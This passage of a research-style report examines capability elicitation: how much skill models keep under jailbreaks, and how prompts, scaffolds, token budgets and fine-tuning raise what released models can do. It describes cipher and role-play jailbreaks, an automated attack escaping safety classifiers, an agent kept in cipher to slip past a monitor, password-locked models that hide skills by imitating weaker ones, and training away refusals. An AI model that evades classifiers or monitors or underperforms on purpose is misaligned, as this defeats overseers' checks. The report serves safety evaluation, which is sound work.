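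### Stronger models pay less

A year later, Zhu, Wang and two colleagues at Anthropic measured the tax on five of the company's models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). They collected 28 attacks. Most came from skilled people who had tried to break Anthropic's safeguards for its bug bounty or for the British and American government AI institutes, and the rest came from published research. Nineteen of the attacks hide the request in a cipher, and the others use methods such as role play or misleading instructions. The researchers applied every attack to five sets of harmless science questions, mostly in biology, and compared each model's scores with its scores under no attack.

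On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its original score, and Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its maximum thinking effort, a setting that lets it reason at length before answering.

| Test | Haiku 4.5, no attack | Haiku 4.5, attacked | Loss | Opus 4.6 (max), no attack | Opus 4.6 (max), attacked | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39% | 92.4% | 87.3% | 6% |
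| WMDP Bio (hazard-related knowledge) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 33% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 2% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 32% | 71.9% | 67.4% | 6% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 30% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0% |
| CloningScenarios (DNA cloning) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 31% | 97.0% | 73.2% | 25% |

The cloning test accounts for nearly two-thirds of the 7.7% average loss for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort. Scores on that test without an attack differ by multiples of about three points, which implies that it has only 33 questions. The 97.0% baseline would then be 32 right answers. If the baseline were 29 right answers instead, the loss on this test would drop from 25% to about 17%. The average loss on the other four tests is 3.5%.

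This version of Opus 4.6 scored higher on all five tests, even under attack, than Sonnet 4.5 did without an attack. At least for questions like these, someone who can break a strong model's safeguards would get more from it than from a weaker model that answers freely.

The small model, Haiku 4.5, lost so much accuracy partly because it often couldn't read the question. In a sample of transcripts, Opus 4.5 decoded ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and accuracy correlated strongly with success at decoding (0.79). Attacks without a cipher still lowered Haiku 4.5's accuracy considerably, but they usually lowered the stronger models' accuracy by less than 10%. Attacks that made the request longer also tended to lower accuracy more. On this evidence, the loss comes mostly from having to work through a disguised request, and removing the refusal itself has little effect, which agrees with what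 researchers found when they edited refusals out.

Performance fell more on reasoning than on recall. Averaged over the models, the loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, where models score far better if they can work step by step, and 12.0% on WMDP Bio, where working step by step makes almost no difference. Zhu and colleagues suggest that handling the disguise and solving the problem compete for the same limited capacity, and that small errors then build up over a chain of steps. They did not test this explanation, and they call the pattern suggestive because it rests on five benchmarks that also differ in other ways.

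An average over 28 attacks is also a poor guide to how much accuracy a capable attacker would lose, since most of the 28 no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers. The strongest, an automated attack known as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, still gets past them. In a trial with 25 harmful biology prompts on three protected models, between 92% and 100% of the exchanges escaped the classifier. Yet under this attack, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost only about 2% of its accuracy on the harmless questions. Elaborate ciphers sometimes escaped the classifier too, but the model lost about a third of its accuracy. The variants of the automated attack that were best at evading the classifier did not reduce accuracy more than the others. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to count on a loss of accuracy in their safety arguments.

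### Why the two studies disagree

The most likely reason that Nikolić and colleagues saw no benefit from stronger models is that none of their Llama models was strong enough. The largest scored 82.8% on the WMDP biology questions without an attack. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the 2026 study, scored 82.2% on the same benchmark. The comparison is approximate because the prompts differed, but it suggests that the strongest model in the first study was about as skilled as the weakest in the second. The tax was smaller for models above that level. Besides differing in size, the newer models can reason at length, unlike the Llama models, and extra thinking effort alone noticeably reduced the losses of Opus 4.6.

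The attacks also differed. The largest losses in the 2025 study came from attacks in which a second model rewrote the request. Nikolić and colleagues told that model not to change the question itself, but a rewrite can still hide or blur a detail, and a good answer to the garbled question is then marked wrong. The 2026 attacks use fixed templates and ciphers, so a model that interprets the prompt correctly recovers the original question word for word. Some of the loss of skill recorded in the earlier study may therefore have come from information lost in the rewriting.

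However, Zhu and colleagues graded every question in a benchmark, counting a refusal to answer a suspicious-looking prompt as a wrong answer, while the earlier study left such cases out. The losses reported in 2026 may therefore include a few leftover refusals, which would make the true loss of skill slightly lower still.

The studies may not actually disagree about hard tasks. The maths problems in the 2025 study all require reasoning, some more than others. The later study compared questions that need reasoning with questions that mostly need memory. An attack could easily hurt reasoning in general without hurting it more on competition maths than on school maths, especially if it had already ruined the model's performance on school maths.

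### What a quiz leaves out

Every test in the 2026 study is multiple-choice. This format is good for measuring what a model knows, even when the model would normally refuse to answer. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) put all 3,668 WMDP questions, on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, to two models with about 8 billion parameters each. With the answer options attached, the models almost never refused, even on questions they usually refused in open form. They got those questions right about as often as the others, so they evidently had the knowledge despite refusing. But recognising the right answer among four is much easier than producing a protocol that works, and a bypass could leave the first ability intact while harming the second.

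Guessing also hides part of the loss. A model that understands nothing still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, and in half of the 2026 study's prompts the options appeared in plain text after the disguised question. Haiku 4.5's fall on WMDP Bio from 82.2% to 55.1% is a loss of 33% of its score, but 47% of the part above chance. For Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, correcting for chance raises the loss only from 2.3% to 3.2%, so the correction makes the difference between weak and strong models look larger.

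Zhu and colleagues also rely on harmless questions, assuming that an attack reduces accuracy as much on the harmful requests it was built for as on ordinary biology. That's a reasonable working assumption, and the alternative would be to grade answers about real weapons. But harmless questions would miss the loss if a model that no longer refuses still gave worse answers than it could to truly harmful requests, as some of Young's edited models may have done.

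The most serious gap concerns long tasks. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues had a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 work as a research agent on 30 open-ended biology tasks, with tools and subordinate agents. It scored 58.6% without an attack. Nine of the attacks lowered that score by 40% on average, whereas the same model lost 8–15% on the single questions. One cipher lowered the score by only 1.7%, while an attack without a cipher lowered it by 75.6%.

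Part of that loss comes from the set-up, in which the researchers made the agent try to stay in cipher from beginning to end. They did this because the agent otherwise decoded its instructions once and then worked in plain language, where a monitor would have caught it. An attacker facing such a monitor would also have to keep the agent in cipher, so a safeguard can increase the loss of skill even when it doesn't stop the attack.

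The 40% figure could be wrong in either direction. The agent slipped back into plain text in roughly a quarter to three-quarters of its turns, depending on the cipher, and it might have performed worse if it had used the cipher throughout. But the researchers adapted attacks designed for single questions, and an attack designed for agents might reduce performance less. The automated attack that had little effect on quiz scores reduced performance much more here. The researchers attribute this to the attack's wording, which interfered with the agent's instructions and which an attacker could change. The loss of skill is therefore still mostly unknown for tasks that take hours, the tasks on which newer models have improved most visibly.

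The study's authors and all the models it tested come from Anthropic. The main concern is that the trend across Haiku, Sonnet and Opus might reflect how Anthropic trains its models. The authors expect the trend to hold for other model families but did not test any. A self-serving slant is less of a concern, since the study shows an attack getting through Anthropic's own classifiers with little loss of skill. Opus 4.6 is also several releases behind Claude Fable 5.2, so if the trend has continued, the loss of skill on single questions is probably smaller now.

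### Ten ways to ask

To measure how much skill survived each attack, Zhu and colleagues tried ten prompts for every question. In one prompt they told the model to answer immediately, and in others to reason first, criticise its own draft, or start by writing out the decoded question. They reported the best of the ten scores for each attack and test, and did the same when there was no attack. No prompt scored best in more than about a fifth of the 840 combinations of model, test and attack. Haiku 4.5 most often did best when told to answer immediately, while Opus 4.6 at maximum effort most often did best when told to decode first, probably because it could follow the extra steps.

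The study of a bypass therefore includes a good deal of elicitation. These prompts count as elicitation under the earlier test because they also raise scores when no safeguard is in the way. On GPQA Diamond with no attack, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort scored 59.1% when it had to answer immediately and 92.4% with the best of the ten prompts, a difference of 33 points. The average attack then lowered the score by five points.

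## How prompts, tools and computing raise what a released model can do

Opus 4.6's 33-point gain on GPQA Diamond came from a change of prompt. The better prompts also let the model write out its reasoning before it answered, so some of the gain came from clearer instructions and some from extra computing. Most elicitation combines methods like this. Goemans and colleagues distinguish three kinds of gain: inference gain from extra computing, systems gain from prompts, tools, scaffolds or narrow fine-tuning, and asset gain from restricted assets. They call all three non-model gains because none requires a better base model.

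These gains differ in who can obtain them. Anyone with money can buy more computing, though they pay again for every task. A good scaffold takes skill to build, but once its design is public, anyone can copy it. Gains that depend on classified data are limited to the very few people who hold it.

### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

A prompt tells the model what the task is and what counts as completing it, and can also determine whether the model makes a serious attempt. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an experiment on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. A researcher gave Claude Mythos Preview a scaffold for posing and testing hypotheses, and asked it to improve on the best published attacks against weakened versions of the cipher. The first runs ended with messages that AES was too hard. The researcher then wrote that models tend to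 think the problem is impossible, so they don't try, and need a good amount of prompting. Claude rewrote its own scaffold to look for new ideas. Over the next three days it received only three more substantive messages, which mostly told it to keep to the target and not settle for easy results. It found an attack on a version with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but still far too slow to use.

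In the earlier formula, that first message raised *a*, the chance of a real attempt, just as a bypass does. But this was elicitation, because no safeguard had stopped the model and Anthropic wanted the attack. A tester who stopped after the first runs would have concluded that the model couldn't do the work. The message doesn't account for the whole result, though, because the model also got a new scaffold and produced several hundred million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) before it had the main idea.

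Tools give a model information it lacks and let it take actions that it can't take by writing text. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, describe an early example, Toolformer. It is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that was trained to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine and two other tools. On tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, it beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no tools.

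A scaffold organises the model's planning, memory and checking, so its design can matter a good deal even when the model stays the same. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five leading scaffolds that all ran GPT-4o on the same 300 software problems. The best one solved 147, but at least one of the five solved 184. The paper treats the 37 extra problems as ones the model could have solved in the best scaffold if people had designed it better. This probably overstates the effect of design, because a model that fails once may succeed on the next try, so five runs of a single scaffold would also solve more problems in total than one run.

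### Trying again

If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

because (1 − *p*)^*k* is the chance that every attempt fails. With *p* = 0.05 and *k* = 50, all 50 attempts fail about 8% of the time, so the model succeeds at least once about 92% of the time. A skill that looks negligible in a single test can be nearly dependable for someone who can afford to repeat it.

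The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Suppose instead that the 5% is an average over many office networks, and that Larch always breaks into one network in 20 and never into the other 19. Fifty attempts on each network would leave the success rate at 5%. If half the networks were impossible for Larch to break into and each attempt on the rest had a 10% chance, 50 attempts on each network would succeed against just under half of all the networks.

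For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). On 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, one long attempt with up to 5 million tokens succeeded 42% of the time on average. When the same tokens were split among ten shorter attempts, at least one attempt was right 61% of the time. Their other results imply that each short attempt alone would have succeeded roughly 30% of the time or more. If ten attempts at 30% were independent, at least one would succeed 97% of the time, so the models must have failed many of the same questions on every attempt.

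Someone must also be able to recognise the right answer. A successful break-in is easy to recognise, because the model either reaches the protected file or doesn't. A novice with 50 protocols for a toxin may have no way to tell which two or three are correct, and choosing one at random brings the chance of success back to 5%.

McFadyen and colleagues tested how much models benefit from being told whether their answers are right, by letting them submit answers repeatedly within one run. On Humanity's Last Exam, later submissions raised the success rate 25 points above that of the first when the researchers gave this feedback, and 9 points when they didn't. Even the 9-point figure overstates the gain, because a run counted as a success if any answer it submitted was correct. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse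 one.

Longer reasoning is also a form of search, but within a single attempt. The model can run code, read the error and change its approach, whereas a fresh attempt starts without that knowledge. A long attempt eventually exceeds the amount of text the model can consider at once, so scaffolds now often replace the older part with a summary the model writes, which is called compaction.

### Early measurements of the gain

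It is hard to compare the benefit of a calculator with that of a better prompt when they are measured on different tests, because ten points on a maths test aren't the same amount of progress as ten points on a coding test. Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. They measure how well a model trained with an amount of computing *C* performs with and without an enhancement, then estimate *C′*, the training computing that a plain model would need to match the enhanced one. The gain is *C′*/*C*. For example, if a model with a calculator does as well as a plain model trained with five times the computing, the calculator's gain is 5.

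Their estimates for several techniques of the time are below. The one-time cost is for extra training, as a share of the original training cost, and the running cost is a multiple of the plain model's.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
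| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Agent scaffold with memory and search | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | 80 times |
| Trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned science and maths text | About 5 on science, over 67 on maths | 10% | Unchanged |

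These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and often could only set a lower bound, by finding a larger plain model that the enhanced one had beaten. Even if a calculator improves arithmetic as much as 20 times the training would, it is less useful overall, because the extra training would improve nearly everything. The costs are perhaps the more important part of the table. Davidson and colleagues put the computing for GPT-4's training at around $50 million, so an enhancement that costs 0.1% as much would come to $50,000, which far more people can afford than can afford to train a frontier model.

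The same survey is the main quantitative support for asset gain, but the support is weak. Goemans and colleagues cite it to claim that specialised data can improve a model as much as a thousandfold increase in training computing. Two entries in the survey show gains that large. One combines cleaned maths data with a vote among many answers, and the other is OpenAI's early work on training models to follow instructions. Neither used data that only a government could hold. A secret list of software flaws would obviously help a model break into computers, but nobody has published a measurement of how much.

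METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, tried to measure elicitation directly in March 2024. It tested versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing a misconfigured server or answering a question with the help of the web. In METR's simplest scaffold, GPT-4's base model succeeded 5% of the time, and the version that OpenAI had trained further and released in June 2023 succeeded 30% of the time. METR then added better tools and a second model that scored eight possible actions at each step and chose the best. This raised the rate to 38%, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

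Most of the improvement thus came from training that OpenAI had already done, and METR's considerable further effort added little. METR's researchers suspected that the model could still do better, partly because they could fine-tune it only in the limited way OpenAI offers customers. They had also spent only a day or two on prompting the base model, which may exaggerate the jump from 5% to 30%. Two popular public scaffolds, AutoGPT and one built with LangChain, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model, so careless elicitation can make a model look less capable than it is. Each run could use up to 500,000 tokens, and performance had levelled off by that point.

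### More tokens, harder tasks

Newer models keep improving far beyond that limit. In work published in March 2026, AISI and the security firm Irregular gave their private hacking exercises to models released through November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, a hundred times METR's budget, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of its tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which is a little over five points per doubling.

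An attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testing is still expensive, mainly because evaluators need to run many tasks several times each, whereas an attacker may care about only one target. Past some point, a larger token budget raises the cost per success for both, because the extra tokens mostly prolong runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake.

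AISI's later report, *More compute, more capability*, expresses the effect as a time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. On narrow hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest ones first. One of AISI's exercises is a 32-step attack on a simulated network, which would take an expert around 20 hours. No model finished it with less than 30 million tokens. With a smaller budget, every model would have stopped partway, as Larch did in its testers' exercise.

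Larger budgets don't help with everything. McFadyen and colleagues compared typical evaluation budgets with much larger ones and averaged the results over six models released between May 2025 and March 2026.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest tested | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
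| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The two software benchmarks gained little because their usual budgets were already large. AISI found that performance on them rose by about 25% between budgets of 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within a budget of 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit, and a model that gives medical advice gets no such feedback. If that is right, budgets matter more to estimates of a model's hacking skill than to estimates of how well it can advise someone in a laboratory,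 though AISI hasn't tested laboratory advice in the same way.

### A signature scheme and some old letters

A colleague of the researcher who attacked AES used Mythos Preview to attack HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Digital signatures let a browser confirm that a website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic gave the model a scaffold in which several copies could work together, with mathematical software and access to published papers. The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. One copy of the model rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work.

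The whole job took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break. According to The Hacker News (2026), HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, the day after Anthropic announced the attack.

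The case shows that a model can produce a surprising and potentially hazardous result without anyone bypassing a safeguard. It is weaker evidence about whether anyone had underestimated Mythos, because Anthropic didn't publish an earlier estimate of this skill. Anthropic also didn't report running the model on HAWK with fewer tools or less computing, so we can't tell how much of the result came from the model and how much from the set-up. A cryptography blog post from that week, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), describes Mythos as still unreleased, so the attack shows what a developer could get from its own model, which may be more than a customer could.

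Both of Anthropic's results also depended on checking. The HAWK attack runs from start to finish on a computer, so the model could test it by recovering a key. The AES attack is far too slow to run, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

The historical ciphers that people solved in the autumn of 2026 show what an ordinary user can do with a released model. *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, describes how Carter Church, an AI engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read a coded 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The model broke the cipher in six hours, and Church needed to learn very little about codebreaking or the period. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, said in October that AI had cracked most of them since mid-September.

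Church thinks AI mainly contributes "persistence". Historians knew how to attack many of these ciphers but had more pressing work, so the letters went unread. A correct solution is also easy to recognise, since it turns symbols into sensible French. The historian Benjamin Breen considers this the most important condition for success with current models. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026), he asks whether a possible solution to any given problem "can be clearly proven or disproven". Tomokiyo expects some ciphers to remain unsolved for years because too little related material survives.

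People solved the ciphers soon after powerful new models came out, so the whole wave of solutions shouldn't be attributed to elicitation. If people were using much the same methods as before, most of the improvement came from the models. AFP's report also doesn't compare GPT-6 Astra with and without better prompts or tools, but it does show that a person without specialist training can sometimes supply everything a released model needs.

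### GPT-5 before and after release

GPT-5 is a better case for comparing estimates because OpenAI published detailed cyber results and outsiders tried the model soon afterwards. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5's main reasoning version was about as good at hacking challenges as its earlier model o3. Without hints, it failed all five of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, and the company judged that the GPT-5 models fell below its "High" threshold for cyber risk. OpenAI added that its results were probably lower bounds, since better scaffolds or elicitation could raise them substantially.

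OpenAI accounted for repeated attempts by running each network attack 30 times and using the chance of at least one success in 12 tries as its main measure. But 30 failures don't rule out a small chance of success on each try. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a one in five chance of failing all 30 times, yet an attacker who used it 50 times would probably succeed at least once.

The main version may also have been capable of more than its results showed. A smaller version, GPT-5-thinking-mini, did much better on the network attacks and solved one of them without hints. OpenAI thought this was probably because the larger model tended to stop sooner.

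On 15 August, XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, published its own results in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025). It reported that its agent passed 79% of an internal benchmark with GPT-5, compared with 55% with its previous mix of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models. In tests against real websites, the company said, the agent broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time. XBOW's platform gives the agent tools made for language models, because ordinary tools such as web browsers are awkward for models to use. The platform also has specialised agents for different kinds of flaw, a coordinator that assigns the work, and validators that check each finding.

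These are a vendor's figures for its own product. XBOW kept its platform the same and changed the model, so the rise from 55% to 79% shows GPT-5's advantage over other models inside that platform. The title suggests that the figures measure how much the platform adds, but that would require running GPT-5 with and without it on the same tasks. XBOW's tasks also involved finding flaws in websites, while OpenAI's network exercises required a chain of steps.

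The figures still give some reason to doubt the comparison with o3. De Moor and Ziegler say that o3 had disappointed on their platform, whereas GPT-5 brought the largest jump they had seen. Two models can perform alike in a plain set-up and very differently in a strong one, and evaluators who test only in the plain set-up will then misjudge whether the new model is more dangerous than the old one.

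Researchers at Palisade Research, who were not selling a scaffold, got impressive results with simple prompts and existing tools. In *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in three live hacking contests by pasting the challenges into ChatGPT or using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. They told the model that it was a professional player and asked for a full solution. When a solution failed, they showed the model the error message. GPT-5 came 25th of 368 active teams in the hardest contest, and it can't have memorised the answers because the challenges were new.

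This shows that a subscriber could get strong hacking performance from GPT-5 with very little effort. It doesn't contradict OpenAI's judgement about the threshold, because contest puzzles are self-contained and Reworr and colleagues agreed that models of the time couldn't yet carry out a full operation alone. OpenAI first applied its safeguards for High cyber capability to a general-purpose model in March 2026, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

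### Do better models need less help?

Palisade's result with a two-line prompt also supports the view that the gap between tested and achievable performance has shrunk. Developers now train models to use tools, plan and reason at length, so users no longer have to add these abilities themselves. METR's 2024 experiment had pointed the same way. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, which solved 33% of the software problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark with weak elicitation and 62% with strong elicitation. *Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that a newer frontier model solved about 74% of them in a deliberately minimal scaffold.

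*Harness Engineering* offers the hypothesis that the first few additions, such as a way to run commands and edit files, bring most of the benefit, and that further work mainly makes an agent safer or more pleasant to use. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports findings consistent with the related idea that stronger models increasingly work out the procedures that developers used to build in.

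Splitting a budget among several attempts also helped newer models less than older ones on all five benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues used. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

Yet the same models gain more than their predecessors from a longer single attempt, at least on hacking tasks. AISI found that the horizon of the best models had grown about 60% faster over the past year when it allowed 50 million tokens than when it allowed 2.5 million. So a clever scaffold probably adds less than it used to on ordinary work, while a low token budget now limits models more. Elaborate scaffolds may be an exception. Goemans and colleagues argue that standard tools help less as models improve, but that complex multi-agent systems can help more because only a capable model can use them. The work on HAWK fits that argument but can't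 confirm it, because it is a single case without a comparison.

Goemans and colleagues argue that gains from outside the model let more people reach a given level of skill, even if the base model still limits what those gains can achieve. For example, one technique for combining many attempts brought an open-weight model with only 4 billion parameters level with o3-mini, a much stronger reasoning model, on some tests. They accept that most striking demonstrations have used models at or near the frontier.

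Evaluators sometimes have a practical reason to keep token budgets low. The AI Security Institute still caps its time-horizon tests at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold, because without the cap the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. It acknowledges that the resulting figures understate what those models can do.

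## Cases that fit neither description cleanly

Unlike better prompts, tools and token budgets, fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Suppose the developer had let the consultant train Larch on 50 records of earlier practice break-ins, and Larch had got through the network only after that training. In the formula success = *a* × *c*, the training would have raised *c*, the chance that a real attempt succeeds. But *c* would rise in the same way whether the records drew out a skill Larch already had from pretraining or taught it a new one.

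### Drawn out or taught?

Whether a skill was latent or absent affects who else could produce it in a model. A few examples may be enough to bring out a latent skill, so someone with little money might be able to do it. Someone teaching an absent skill has to collect the knowledge first, which usually takes an expert if the field is hazardous. A score taken before training doesn't distinguish the two cases, because the model may start at zero in both.

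Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding skills on purpose. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to do a task well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Then they tried to recover the skill without the password. On tasks that call for a long answer, such as writing a program, fine-tuning on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. On multiple-choice exam questions, it took a few hundred demonstrations.

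Two further results suggest that the training released a skill the models already had rather than teaching them a new one. Demonstrations of one kind of problem also unlocked other kinds, even some that the researchers had locked with a different password. When the demonstrations came from a fairly weak model, the locked models ended up scoring higher than it did, so at least the extra performance must have come from a source other than the demonstrations.

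*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with a new way of hiding the skill. According to a forum summary of the paper, fine-tuning was again the most effective method, worked examples in the prompt did fairly well, and pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction did not.

In these experiments, the researchers know the skill is there because they locked it. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that with an ordinary model, it may be unclear whether fine-tuning elicits a hidden skill or reintroduces a lost one. Their rule of thumb for prompts is that a model possesses a skill if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a prompt is unreasonable if it effectively provides the skill. For example, it's reasonable to ask a model to translate French words like a professional, but not to paste in a French dictionary. Fine-tuning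 needs a similar rule, and the obvious candidate is a limit on the amount of training.

The number of examples is a poor way to measure that amount. For a model that is guessing, the correct letter out of four carries about two bits of information, while a working program carries far more, which probably explains why the exam questions took hundreds of examples. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, therefore count bits. If a model gives the right answer a probability *p*, they score its surprise as −log₂ *p*, which is one bit when *p* is a half and three bits when *p* is an eighth. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), is

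EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × *L*

where ℓ₁ is the model's surprise at the first training example before it trains on that example, ℓ₂ is its surprise at the second, and so on. *L* is the finished model's average surprise at examples it has never seen. The result estimates how much the model took from the data that also helps it with new questions.

For instance, say Larch trains on 100 examples, starting at three bits of surprise per example and finishing at one. If the skill was latent, Larch's surprise might stay at three bits for five examples and then drop to one for the other 95. That adds up to 110 bits, and subtracting 100 × 1 leaves an EDL of 10. If Larch had to learn the skill, its surprise might fall steadily and average two bits, for a total of 200 and an EDL of 100. The scores before and after training are identical in the two cases, but the second took ten times as much information.

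Donoway and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with training only a small add-on, using models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. When the skill was latent, the add-on began to fall behind once it had to absorb about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter, compared with more than 1 bit per parameter when the skill was new. They report a roughly hundredfold gap between the two thresholds. *Bits That Count*, which uses the same measure, also finds that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching does to reach comparable performance.

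Another approach is to count the parameters that have to change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovers 95% of it. A hundred parameters stored at 32 bits each hold at most 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph. It's hard to see how anyone could teach a model much chemistry in 400 bytes, so most of the capability that training brought out must already have been in the model.

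Neither measure gives a sharp boundary. EDL depends on the training method as well as the model and data. It also rises when a model is only learning the expected answer format, unless the evaluator scores just the answer itself. A skill can also change category. When researchers first taught models a prerequisite, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, training that had looked like teaching then looked like elicitation, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of 10 to 100. If the consultant had trained Larch on general network administration in March and on the 50 records in April, the April training would look like elicitation, though the two months together might have taught Larch most of what it used.

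A small amount of training doesn't show that *c* rose, either. Fine-tuning on very few examples can also remove refusals, which raises *a*, the chance of a real attempt, so the trained model still has to be tested on tasks it never refused.

### One training run, two changes

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train it to stop refusing and to gain new skills in the same round of training. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI before the company released its open-weight model gpt-oss. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and who could train the model further but not build one like it from scratch.

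Researchers made one version of the model by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell almost to zero, and its general scores held up. They trained two other versions for skill, one in biology with a web browser and specialist data, and one in hacking with a command line. They tested the released model, the model without refusals and the model with both changes, which correspond to the invented figures of 2%, 20% and 55% for Larch, so they could tell how much each change contributed.

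This separation mattered most in biology. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused, whereas the fully trained version beat a human expert baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the lost refusals, which raised *a*, and the browser, which raised *c*. A reader who saw only the two scores might instead conclude that training had given the model expert knowledge it previously lacked.

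Training did little to improve the model's hacking. The released model had never refused those tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The trained version made no use of browsing in 74% of attempts, and its gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. Neither o3 nor any version of the model got through any of the simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up on promising approaches too early, which the model's extensive earlier training was already meant to correct.

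To judge whether release would add to the danger, the team compared gpt-oss with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, and with three open-weight models from other companies. The fully trained gpt-oss scored below o3 on nearly everything, and OpenAI had already placed o3 below its "High" threshold in both fields. In biology, it matched or slightly outscored the open-weight models. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its safety advisory group reviewed the work and agreed that the model did not reach High even with this training, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

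OpenAI had an interest in that answer, but it tilted the comparison with other open models against itself by training only its own model for harm. The worst-case claim is less secure because the training sets were small, the scaffolds were simple, and nobody tried restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models. If each release is only slightly more capable than the last, every one can pass that test even as the models eventually become dangerous.

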